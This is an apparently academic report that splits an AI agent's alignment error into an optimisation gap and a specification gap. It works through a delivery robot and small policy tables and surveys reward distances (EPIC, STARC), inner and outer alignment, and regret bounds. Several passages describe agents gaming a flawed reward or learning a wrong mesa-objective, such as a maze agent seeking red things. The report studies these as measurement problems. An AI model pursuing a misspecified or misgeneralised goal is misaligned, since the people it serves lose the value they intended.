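# Splitting alignment error into an optimisation gap and a specification gap, and when the two bound the total

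## The intended objective, the specified objective and what the agent achieves

Designers of machine-learning systems usually write down an objective, a number that good behaviour should make large, and run a learning algorithm to search for behaviour that scores well on it. The resulting agent can fall short in two ways. It may score worse on the written objective than it could have, and the objective may reward something other than what the designers wanted, so that they would lose value even if the agent scored perfectly. The value lost overall is the total alignment error. The part due to imperfect optimisation is the optimisation gap, and the part due to the wrong objective is the specification gap.

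The distinction is useful because the two gaps have different remedies. More data, a larger model or longer training can shrink an optimisation gap, while a specification gap calls for a different objective. Bounding an agent's total error also requires knowing how the two gaps combine, and simply adding them is not enough.

### A delivery robot

For example, the owner of a robot that carries parcels between the floors of an office building might train it with a score based on speed. She also cares a lot about parcels arriving unbroken, but the score doesn't include breakage, perhaps because the robot can't detect it.

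The robot's policy, written π, is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a policy as a map from the sequence of past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. The deployed policy, π̂, is the one the owner puts to work. The same policy does better on some days than on others, because lifts fill up and people step into corridors. One therefore compares policies by expected value, the average score over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

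The specified objective, S, is the reward, loss or score that the designers use to train or select the agent. For example, the robot might earn 30 points for a delivery, minus one point for every minute it takes. The intended objective, U, is what the designers want, also written as a score for outcomes. For this owner, U is the same score minus another 100 points if the parcel is broken. J_S(π) and J_U(π) are the expected scores of policy π on S and U.

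When S is wrong, it is often because it leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), the agent's reward function depends on only some of the world's attributes. The robot is a small example, since its reward covers one attribute out of two. U measures the whole job, not just caution, so a robot that never left the post room would break nothing but still serve its owner badly. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed the test problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* the same way. An agent that does nothing, and so does no harm, can score lower on the intended measure than one that reaches its goal unsafely.

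Suppose that training could have produced any of three policies. The careful policy takes a longer route through the quiet corridors. The racing policy takes the shortest route at full speed and hits things. The deployed policy also races and hits things just as often, but it takes wrong turns that add four minutes.

| Policy | Minutes | Parcels broken | J_S | J_U | J_U − J_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
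| Careful | 12 | 1% | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| Racing | 5 | 20% | 25 | 5 | −20 |
| Deployed (π̂) | 9 | 20% | 21 | 1 | −20 |

Regret is the value lost, under a given objective, by using a policy instead of the best one for that objective. A policy therefore has a separate regret for each objective used to judge it. The deployed robot's regret is 4 points under S, where the racing policy is best, and 16 points under U, where the careful policy is best.

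### The quantities in symbols

Write Π for the set of available policies, π_U for the policy in Π with the highest J_U, and π_S for the policy in Π with the highest J_S. The analysis needs four quantities:

- Total alignment error: T = J_U(π_U) − J_U(π̂)
- Optimisation gap: O = J_S(π_S) − J_S(π̂)
- Specification gap: N = J_U(π_U) − J_U(π_S)
- Discrepancy of a policy: D(π) = J_U(π) − J_S(π)

T and O are both regrets of the deployed policy, T under the intended objective and O under the specified one. N (for "normative") is the regret, under the intended objective, of the policy that would score highest on the specified objective, which nobody may ever have run. For the robot, T is 17 − 1 = 16, O is 25 − 21 = 4 and N is 17 − 5 = 12. None of the three can be negative, since each subtracts a policy's score from the best score in the same set.

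D can be positive or negative. It is negative when a policy scores higher on the specified objective than on the intended one. D is negative for all three policies here, and most negative for the two reckless ones. The subtraction makes sense only if U and S are in the same units, and in this example both are measured in points.

If several policies tie for the highest J_S, N depends on which one the analyst picks as π_S, and a cautious analyst picks the one that does worst on U. For this robot, N + O equals T (12 + 4 = 16) only because the deployed policy breaks parcels exactly as often as the racing one.

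The size of O also depends on which policies Π contains. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) compares a trained model with the best function of any kind, including functions that no network of the chosen design could represent, and splits the model's excess error on the specified objective into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of the model class, estimation error from training on a finite and unrepresentative sample, and optimisation error from training that does not reach the best fit to that sample. O includes all three if Π contains every conceivable policy. If Π contains only policies the network can represent, O excludes approximation error and is smaller for the same robot.

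Maier and colleagues mark each part as nonnegative, which is true of approximation and estimation error. Their optimisation error can be negative, because a model that fits its training sample imperfectly sometimes does better in the world than one that fits it perfectly. They also give an expression for the model's shortfall on the developer's true goal, which equals T with the sign reversed.

Theorists often assume an upper bound on O without considering a particular training run. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for instance, assumes that training returns an arbitrary policy whose score is within a threshold ε of the best, so O ≤ ε. Because the policy is arbitrary, the robot's owner might get either the deployed policy or the racing one when ε = 4.

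### Where the split comes from

The 2017 gridworlds from researchers at DeepMind are a suite of small test problems on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each problem has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R\*, which it does not. R corresponds to S and R\* to U. In one problem, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent's reward is 50 points for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The performance function subtracts a further 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall, or 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, because it cannot then push the box back. The discrepancy D of a policy in this problem is the negative of its expected penalty.

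Leike and colleagues called a problem a robustness problem if R and R\* are identical, and a specification problem if they differ. They then trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to optimise the visible reward quite well, though they struggled to reach the maximum on the robustness problems and did poorly by the hidden measure on the specification problems. A robustness problem isolates the optimisation gap, because N is zero when U and S coincide. In a specification problem, an agent that scores badly on R\* may have followed a bad reward well or followed it badly, so the classification doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each gap.

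In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, also of DeepMind, described AI safety in terms of ideal, design and revealed specifications. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain these with a robot much like the one above. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, for example that the robot should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what she builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and misplacement. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. The specification gap is the difference between the ideal and design specifications, and the optimisation gap is the difference between the design and revealed specifications. By themselves, these definitions do not quantify either gap.

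The paper on reward modelling by Leike and colleagues, from the same year, defined the step from design to behaviour more precisely. It proposed separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model learns the user's intentions from feedback, while a policy learns to score well on the reward model. The *reward-result gap*, which concerns the "how", is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward the behaviour seems to maximise.

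The causes they list are mostly ordinary: infrequent rewards, training that stalls because of bad settings, too little exploration, and changes in the situations the agent meets. The gap can appear even when the reward model is correct, because an agent that explores too little may never find the best policy.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective of its own. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser and its learned objective the mesa-objective. Their *inner alignment problem* is to close the gap between the learned objective and the training objective, and their *outer alignment problem* is to close the gap between the training objective and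 the programmers' intended goal.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the inner problem as "a kind of reward-result gap" and contrast the outer problem with it. The outer problem lies between the intentions and the reward model, whereas the reward-result gap starts only at the reward model, so the two problems are not quite two halves of that gap. They are easy to mistake for halves because Hubinger and colleagues paraphrase "reward-result gap", the older term, as a difference between what a learned algorithm does and what its programmers want, which is broad enough to cover both problems.

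A more important difference here is that Hubinger and colleagues compare objectives, while O compares scores. They give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. An agent that learns to seek red things has learned the wrong objective, but it can still collect the full reward there, so O is zero. Its mistake shows only in mazes where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

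The lost delivery robot is the reverse case. Its wrong turns lower its score on S by 4 points, but it may have learned exactly the objective its owner specified, which is speed, and navigate badly. It may also act from habit and have no learned objective.

### Other names for the same parts

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) keeps a two-way division but calls the parts alignment and capabilities. It studies people, called principals, who delegate tasks to machines. A self-driving car fails at alignment if it takes the motorway when its passenger would prefer the scenic road, and at capabilities if it picks a bad route because it cannot work out the best one. The paper measures the outcome by the principals' regret, which is the best achievable welfare minus the welfare achieved and has the same form as T.

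Sourbut and colleagues measure capability by putting O on a scale from 0 to 1, according to where the agent's score falls between the worst and best attainable scores. The delivery robot, which gives up 4 of the 7 points between 18 and 25, would have a capability of 3/7. Their measure of alignment is a distance between two normalised utility functions over all outcomes, including outcomes that no competent agent would bring about. It is therefore not a rescaling of N, which measures only the value lost at the one policy with the highest specified score.

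*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes two other ways to divide the problem. The define–optimise division is to first specify an objective that captures what people want, then optimise it. This is close to the division into N and O. The intent–competence division is to first get an agent that is trying to do what a person wants, then make it good at doing so. This splits the problem in a different place, because an agent's intent need not match any objective that its designers wrote down. Kenton and colleagues also use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward, whereas S is only the score.

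*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, names two sources of misalignment: specification gaming, where the specification is flawed, and goal misgeneralisation, which can arise where several goals fit the specification on the training data but differ on new data. An agent's lack of skill is neither, but it also adds to O. Names for the objectives vary too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls S the "proxy reward" and U the "ground truth reward".

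Some authors, including Maier and colleagues, use "inner misalignment" for the whole shortfall on the specified objective, which covers more than a mismatch between a learned objective and the training objective. *Outer vs inner misalignment* acknowledges at the start that the distinction is hard to make precise. In this report, "optimisation gap" and "specification gap" therefore always mean the differences in expected score defined above, and "inner" and "outer" refer to gaps between objectives.

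## Making the two objectives comparable and writing the split

The sizes of T, O and N depend on which policies count as available, which situations the averages cover and what units the scores are in. An analyst has to settle all three first, and in the same way for U and S.

### Policies and situations

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot removes the racing policy from Π because training could not stop this robot's wrong turns. Of the two policies left, the deployed one has the higher J_S (21 against 18), so O falls from 4 to 0 and N rises from 12 to 16. The robot's driving has not changed and T is still 16, but the whole error now counts as specification gap. If she removes the careful policy instead, the racing policy is best under both objectives, so N is 0 and T falls to 4. Π should therefore contain the policies that the designers could have obtained, and anyone who publishes values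 of O and N should describe Π.

The situations matter just as much. Suppose the corridors are empty at night, so that even a fast robot breaks only 1% of its parcels. At night the racing policy has a J_U of 24, the careful one 17 and the deployed one 20, so N is 0 and T is 4. If half the deliveries happen at night, the averages are 14.5, 17 and 10.5, which gives N = 2.5 and T = 6.5. Adding a policy that is careful by day and races by night raises the best average J_U to 20.5, N to 6 and T to 10, even though the robot and its reward are unchanged.

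The same mistake in an objective can also be harmless in one environment and very harmful in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who ranks three states as best, middling and worst, and an agent whose learned reward swaps the last two. While the agent can reach the best state, it goes there and the swap has no effect. If that state becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to the worst state instead of the middling one.

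Maier and colleagues distinguish the population distribution, the situations a system encounters in use, from the empirical distribution, the finite dataset or simulator it trains on. T should normally be an average over the population distribution, because the designers gain or lose value when the system is in use. Some systems change the situations they encounter, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. The analyst should then hold fixed only what the agent cannot influence, such as the starting conditions, and let the policy determine the rest.

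Training objectives also often include regularisation terms, which favour simpler or more robust models, and the analyst has to decide whether to include these in S. According to Maier and colleagues, developers need them only because data and computing power are limited. That is a good reason to leave them out of S and to count any reduction in score they cause as part of O.

### Units

Multiplying S by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes every expected score J_S(π) to aJ_S(π) + b, so the policies keep their order and π_S is still the best. N and T don't change, because both are measured in U. O becomes aO, since b cancels in the subtraction. D(π) becomes J_U(π) − aJ_S(π) − b.

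An engineer might multiply the robot's S by 10 because the learning algorithm works better with larger rewards. The robot's behaviour and its T of 16 could stay the same, but O would go from 4 to 40, and N + O from 16 to 52. Adding a constant does less harm because it moves D by the same amount for every policy, which leaves the difference between any two policies' values of D unchanged.

When an agent earns its reward step by step, two reward functions can look different and still amount to the same S. *Potential shaping* is the standard example. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run the additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore adds the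 same constant b to every policy's expected score.

A designer can also move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward, which leaves every policy's score the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by these two changes and a positive scale factor. Together, these changes turn the expected score J_S into aJ_S + b, as before.

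The analyst has to choose a and b to express O in intended units. One way is to find two outcomes that S scores correctly and set a and b so that S and U agree on both. The robot's owner can use any two deliveries of unbroken parcels that took different times. If she had no such pair, she could still report N and T in units of U and O in units of S, but she could not add them.

The units of U are also arbitrary, so Skalse and colleagues recommend judging a loss relative to the range of the intended objective, max J_U − min J_U, which is the largest difference that the choice of policy can make.

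### Normalising two objectives

A smaller example, which the rest of this section uses, has three policies and objectives that disagree about the best one.

| Policy | J_U | J_S | D = J_U − J_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Sourbut and colleagues normalise objectives before comparing them. They subtract a central value c(u) from a utility function u, then divide the result by its size, measured by a norm m. Scaling or shifting the utilities must scale or shift the central value equally, so that c(au + b) = ac(u) + b. Two utility functions then have the same normalised form exactly when they express the same preferences, including preferences between gambles.

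In their experiments, c is the mean and m is the square root of the sum of squares. If we treat each policy in the table as a single outcome, both objectives have a mean of 8, and subtracting it turns U into (2, −2, 0) and S into (0, 1, −1). Dividing each by its length m, 2.83 for U and 1.41 for S, gives (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, −0.71), which are 1.73 apart. They define alignment as 1 minus half this distance, so here it is 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones.

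The choice of norm affects the answer. In a worked example about self-driving cars, Sourbut and colleagues use simpler arithmetic, with c as the midpoint of the range and m as the largest absolute value. (Their printed formula for c has a minus sign that should be a plus, judging by the numbers in the example.) The same arithmetic turns the table's U into (1, −1, 0) and its S into (0, 1, −1). The largest difference is 2, so alignment is 0, the value for opposite preferences, even though U and S both rank A above C.

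Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and require a strictly convex norm for their general results, which allows the root of the sum of squares but rules out the largest absolute value. Under a strictly convex norm, the midpoint between two different lists of length 1 is always shorter than 1, and only exactly opposite preferences get an alignment of 0.

Normalising deliberately discards scale, so S and 1,000S have the same normalised form. This is right for comparing preferences, but it leaves no way to tell how many points of U correspond to one point of S. Sourbut and colleagues restore the scale, as a ratio of the two norms, in a regret theorem that belongs in the discussion of the bounds.

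### Reward distances: EPIC and STARC

Reward functions for sequential tasks need one more step before anyone compares them, because shaping can change every individual reward. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance for this purpose. They wanted to avoid the usual test of a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and see how well the policy does. If the policy does badly, either the reward is wrong or training failed to optimise a good one, and the test doesn't show which, because it measures only T and not N or O.

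EPIC first replaces each reward function R with a version from which shaping has vanished:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, Y, X′) − R(s, Y, X′) − γR(X, Y, X′)]

Here X and X′ are random states, Y is a random action, and E is the average over them. If a designer shapes the reward by raising Φ(s), the first term falls and the term −R(s, Y, X′) rises by the same amount. The other terms cancel Φ(s′) and any constant.

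The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, then converts it to the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposed ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states this invariance for any real constants, but multiplying one reward by −1 flips the sign of ρ. For the table, ρ is −0.5 and the Pearson distance is 0.87, half the 1.73 found above.

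In tests on a small grid, Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of 0 between a reward given only at certain points and a shaped, rescaled version of it that looked quite different. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, their best policies differ, because the one for Cliff takes a longer route to avoid falling. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff was 0.27, but an analyst who calculated N in the grid without slipping would have got 0.

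The result still depends on which transitions the analyst samples. The same researchers built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on random walks, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a reward learned by regression. Measured on an expert's runs, Mirage's distance was 0.00005. Policies trained on Mirage nevertheless scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the regression reward and −5.2 for those trained on the true reward itself. Mirage's distance was large, at 0.397, only when measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which often got round the wall and then wandered.

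Because EPIC draws X and X′ independently, it also evaluates the reward for impossible moves, such as the robot jumping from the basement to the roof. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for transitions unlike those it was trained on, and proposes a distance called DARD, which uses knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

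Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, criticise both. They show that the EPIC distance can be above 0 for two rewards that rank every policy alike, and that DARD can still depend on impossible moves. Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), computed in three steps:

1. Remove shaping and any redistribution between the results of an action. One method fixes a policy, calculates V(s), the future reward it expects from each state, and replaces the reward for a step with the expected value of R − V(s) + γV(s′).
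2. Divide by a norm, which may be the range max J − min J.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The distance is 0 if and only if the two rewards rank all policies alike. In random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues measured how well each distance correlated with the regret from optimising one reward in place of the other, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norm. Changing the norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873. However, the environments were small and the researchers knew both rewards.

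Estimates in larger environments can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is 0. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which never cancels because the sum uses absolute values. The estimates still put five hand-made rewards in the expected order, with the exact opposite reward farthest away at 1.71. The estimates are therefore better for ranking candidate objectives than for calculating a loss.

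### When people disagree about the intended objective

All of this assumes U is known, but the people affected by a system may want different things. Suppose the robot also serves a tenant who mostly receives documents. He agrees with the owner that a minute is worth one point, but he deducts only 20 points for a broken parcel, where the owner deducts 100. The analyst can treat both scoring rules as candidates for U and calculate every policy's regret under each.

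| Policy | Regret, owner | Regret, tenant | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Racing | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Deployed (π̂) | 16 | 4 | 16 |

For the deployed robot, T is 16 on the owner's view and 4 on the tenant's, so the analyst reports a worst case of 16. O is 4 on both views because S has not changed, and N is 12 on the owner's view and 0 on the tenant's. Each candidate has its own split, so the analyst should report the N that belongs to the worst T and not mix parts from different candidates. Averaging the two penalties would give a single T of 8.4, which matches neither person's view.

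In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that disagreement of this kind involves more than a missing weight. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single utility function can represent human values completely. A common technical response is to keep several objectives and consider only policies that no other policy beats on all of them. Spizzirri replies that a system must still pick one of those policies when it acts, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time.

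Reporting T separately for each candidate mostly avoids this objection, because the report doesn't have to pick a policy. The objection still applies to naming the worst case, because saying that 16 is worse than 4 assumes that the owner's points and the tenant's points are worth the same. Here the agreed value of a minute makes the two scales comparable. Without it, the tenant could multiply his scale by 10, and his regret of 40 would become the worst case. When nothing makes the scales comparable, the analyst should list every candidate's T as a share of that candidate's range and leave out the maximum.

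Someone also has to decide who is on the list. Spizzirri adds that a fixed list goes out of date as a system changes the world in which people formed their values, so the worst case over today's candidates won't always be the worst case.

### Splitting reported scores

With a policy set, situations, units and a U (or several) in place, the analyst can write the split. There are three forms in use, and they answer different questions. The simplest uses the best attainable scores, J_U\* = J_U(π_U) and J_S\* = J_S(π_S), and the score that the deployed policy reports on S:

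J_U\* − J_S(π̂) = (J_U\* − J_S\*) + (J_S\* − J_S(π̂))

If C is the deployed policy in the table, this becomes 10 − 7 = (10 − 9) + (9 − 7), or 3 = 1 + 2. The second bracket, 2, is O. The first bracket, 1, compares the best score on one objective with the best score on another. It differs from N, which is 10 − 6 = 4.

The left side equals T + D(π̂), here 2 + 1, rather than T, because the equation doesn't include the deployed policy's value under U. It gives the total error only if S scores the deployed policy correctly. For the delivery robot, it is 17 − 21 = −4. The robot appears to beat the best policy by 4 points but actually falls 16 short, because S overrates it by 20. Adding a constant to S would also change the left side without changing how any policy behaves.

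### Splitting a distance

Another form compares objectives and leaves policies out. Let L be the learned objective, assuming the trained system has one, and let d be a distance such as EPIC or STARC. Then:

d(U, L) ≤ d(U, S) + d(S, L)

This is the triangle inequality, which states that a direct route is never longer than a detour. It always holds here because both distances are pseudometrics, which satisfy the inequality by definition but, unlike ordinary distances, can be 0 between two different functions. The terms on the right correspond to the outer and inner alignment problems of Hubinger and colleagues. Gleave and colleagues use the inequality to evaluate learned rewards when querying the true reward takes a lot of time or money. A team can build a stand-in once, establish that it lies within ε of the true reward, and then measure many learned rewards against it. Adding ε to each measured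 distance gives an upper bound on the distance to the true reward.

The inequality doesn't give the intended value lost, because turning a distance into a loss requires a further theorem. Suppose the system in the table learned an objective L that scores A at 7, B at 8 and C at 9. L and S are both 0.87 from U, but an agent that optimises L perfectly picks C and loses 2 points of intended value, while one that optimises S perfectly picks B and loses 4. An objective that scored A at 9, B at 8 and C at 7 would be 0.5 from U, yet an agent that optimised it perfectly would lose nothing.

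Gleave and colleagues prove one for EPIC. Let K be a number such that the sampled distribution, multiplied by K, gives every transition at least the probability that either optimal policy gives it at any time. In finite environments:

N ≤ 16K‖R_U‖d(U, S)/(1 − γ)

where ‖R_U‖ is the size of the intended reward function. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 16 times that size. With K = 10 it is 160 times, which is more than an agent would collect by earning a reward of that size at every step. Uniform sampling guarantees only that K need not exceed the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 40,000 for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions.

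Skalse and colleagues object that ‖R_U‖ can be very large even when the best and worst policies score almost the same, for instance if the large rewards are attached to moves that never occur. They prove that if J_S(π₂) ≥ J_S(π₁), the intended value lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is at most a constant times the range of J_U times the STARC distance. They also prove a matching lower bound, that for some such pair of policies the loss is at least another constant times the same product. The theorems establish that the constants exist in a given environment but don't give their values, so an analyst who wants a number in points still has to find them.

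The condition on J_S determines which part of the error the STARC bound covers. The condition always holds for π₁ = π_U and π₂ = π_S, which gives a bound on N. The deployed delivery robot scores 21 on S, above the careful policy's 18, so the bound also covers the robot's T. Policy C scores 7 on S, below policy A's 8, so for C the theorem bounds N but not T.

### Splitting regret

The last form measures everything as lost value, so it is the one to use for a statement about T. It starts from the definition:

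T = J_U(π_U) − J_U(π̂)

Add and subtract J_U(π_S), the intended value of the policy that is best under S:

T = [J_U(π_U) − J_U(π_S)] + [J_U(π_S) − J_U(π̂)]

The first bracket is N. In the second, replace each J_U(π) with J_S(π) + D(π), which is the definition of D rearranged:

T = N + J_S(π_S) + D(π_S) − J_S(π̂) − D(π̂)

The two J_S terms make up O, so:

**T = N + O + D(π_S) − D(π̂)**

The derivation uses no assumption about training, about how good S is or about whether the agent has goals. It only requires that every term refers to the same policies and situations, and that N and D(π_S) use the same π_S if several policies tie. Applied to the table, where π_S is B, it gives:

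| Deployed policy | N | O | D(π_S) − D(π̂) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

If C is deployed, the total error is 2, which is 4 less than N + O, because S overrates B by 3 points and underrates C by 1. B is optimal under S but has a total error of 4, so an agent that optimises S less well and deploys C serves its designers better. Compared with B, C scores 2 points lower on S but has 2 points more intended value. In the extreme case, an agent that fails to find B and lands on A has no alignment error, even though N is 4 and O is 1.

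Changing the units changes the parts, but the equation still holds. If S doubles, O for policy C becomes 4, D(B) becomes −12 and D(C) becomes −6, and the sum is 4 + 4 − 12 + 6 = 2 as before. Recomputing the sum in different units is therefore a useful check on arithmetic. Because the parts depend on the units, a claim such as "most of the error comes from optimisation" means little unless its author states how a and b were chosen.

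In practice nobody may know π_S, since finding it means solving the training problem perfectly. The equation still holds if any other policy replaces π_S throughout, such as the highest-scoring one found so far. The term that replaces O is then the deployed policy's shortfall from this substitute policy, which can be negative if the deployed policy scores higher on S. The term that replaces N is the intended value that the substitute policy loses, which someone can measure by running that policy.

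## When the two gaps bound the total

Suppose an agent has two available policies, a and b, and training returns b.

| Policy | J_S | J_U | D = J_U − J_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| b (deployed) | 9.9 | 0 | −9.9 |

Policy a is the best under both objectives, so N is 0. O is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. The two gaps therefore add up to 0.1 points, but T is 10, the largest possible loss. This shows that the inequality T ≤ N + O is false in general.

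The missing 9.9 points come from the discrepancy terms, since T = N + O + D(π_S) − D(π̂) = 0 + 0.1 + 0 + 9.9. N is calculated for policy a, which nobody deployed, and O is calculated for policy b using the objective that overrates it.

A third policy that scores 0 on both objectives rules out a difference in units as the explanation. With only the first two policies, U equals 100S − 990, so S ranks them and all their mixtures correctly, and the STARC distance of Skalse and colleagues between S and U is 0. The loss of 0.1 points of S could then look small only because one point of S is worth 100 points of U. With the third policy added, S and U agree on two policies 10 points apart, which fixes the exchange rate at one to one, while N, O and T stay the same.

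### A bound that always holds

To get a valid bound, start from the definition of T and replace J_U with J_S + D at both policies:

T = J_U(π_U) − J_U(π̂) = J_S(π_U) − J_S(π̂) + D(π_U) − D(π̂)

No policy scores higher on S than π_S, so J_S(π_U) ≤ J_S(π_S). The first two terms on the right are therefore at most O:

**T ≤ O + D(π_U) − D(π̂)**

In the opening example this gives 0.1 + 0 + 9.9 = 10, exactly T. In general the bound exceeds T by J_S(π_S) − J_S(π_U), which is how much less the designers' preferred policy scores on S than π_S does. The delivery robot's bound is 4 − 1 + 20 = 23, but its T is 16, because the careful policy scores 7 points less on S than the racing one. The owner learns nothing from a bound of 23, since J_U ranges only from 1 to 17 and no policy could lose more than 16 points. Comparing a bound on T with the range of J_U shows whether the bound is informative.

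The proof requires measuring O against a set of policies that includes π_U. If training had found only policy b, and the designer took b's score as the best attainable, O would appear to be 0 and the bound would come out as 9.9, less than the true T of 10.

Discrepancies limit the specification gap N as well as the total T, although N does not appear in the inequality. Replacing π̂ with π_S makes O zero and T equal to N, so N ≤ D(π_U) − D(π_S).

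The discrepancy spread is the largest value of D minus the smallest over the available policies. D(π_U) − D(π̂) cannot exceed it, so:

**T ≤ O + discrepancy spread**

If |D(π)| is at most ε for every policy, the spread is at most 2ε and T ≤ O + 2ε. No smaller bound on T is possible if only O and ε are known. Suppose policies X and Y both score 5 on S, but X is worth 6 under U and Y is worth 4, so ε is 1. If training returns Y, O is 0 and T is 2, which equals O + 2ε. If Y instead scored 4.5 on S and were worth 3.5 under U, O would be 0.5 and T would be 2.5, again equal to O + 2ε.

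The spread is usually the better number to report, because adding a constant to S can change ε but not the spread. In the opening example ε is 9.9, so O + 2ε is 19.9. Subtracting 4.95 from every score on S changes the discrepancies to 4.95 and −4.95, so O + 2ε falls to 10.

### Two policies matter, and one of them is unknown

The spread covers every policy, but the first inequality depends on D at only two, π_U and π̂. The designers can estimate D(π̂) by running π̂ and scoring the results under both objectives. They do not have π_U, so they have to bound D(π_U) by argument, usually by bounding D for every policy. This is more than they need, because many terrible policies could score too highly under S without affecting T, provided that training returned none of them.

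T is large when S underrates π_U or overrates π̂, which are errors of opposite sign. If S never underrates a policy by more than ε₁ and never overrates one by more than ε₂, then T ≤ O + ε₁ + ε₂. If S errs in only one direction, by at most δ, the bound is therefore O + δ rather than O + 2δ.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. They want a language model's answers to win as many pairwise comparisons as possible against any competitor, even if people's preferences differ somewhat from the estimated ones. Their U is the worst-case win rate over all preference tables within a distance ρ of the estimate, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model and plus a matching penalty on the competitor. This worst case is hard to compute, so they replace it in two steps with something easier.

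First, they ignore preference tables in which any probability is within δ of 0 or 1. Taking the worst case over fewer tables cannot lower a policy's score, and they prove that it raises the score by at most δ for every policy they allow. The policy with the best new score therefore has an original score within δ of the best that any allowed policy can achieve.

Second, Ahmed and colleagues replace the hard limit ρ with a penalty on distance, whose rate is at least γ_min. This lowers every policy's score by between 0 and ργ_min. After both steps, D lies between −δ and ργ_min, so T ≤ O + δ + ργ_min. With δ = 0.01, ρ = 0.01 and γ_min = 2.5, the specification error adds at most 0.035, on a scale where win rates run from 0 to 1. The proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. A γ_min of 2.5 requires a τ of at least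 0.1, and a smaller γ_min requires a larger τ.

This works because both objectives are formulas over the same tables, so a proof can cover every policy. The proof bounds the loss from the simplification, but it can't establish that the worst-case win rate is what people want. When U is a person's judgement, the designers usually know the error only on average over a sample. The best achievable guarantee then gets worse with the square root of a coverage factor, a rate that *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) credits to Huang and colleagues.

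### Errors at each step

Many agents earn reward step by step, and designers may find it easier to limit the error in one step's reward than the error in a policy's total. Suppose the two reward functions never differ by more than ε at any step, and the discount factor is γ. The error in a policy's total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which sums to ε/(1 − γ). Doubling this limits the spread:

**T ≤ O + 2ε/(1 − γ)**

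With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 2 points. How much this matters depends on how widely the available policies' returns vary. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy could in principle collect 100 points, but if all the available policies earn between 60 and 63, a loss of 2 is most of the difference between the best and the worst.

If scores are averages per step rather than discounted totals, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears, because an average of errors that are each at most ε is also at most ε. The bound is then T ≤ O + 2ε. Here one can also replace 2ε with the largest per-step value of U − S minus the smallest.

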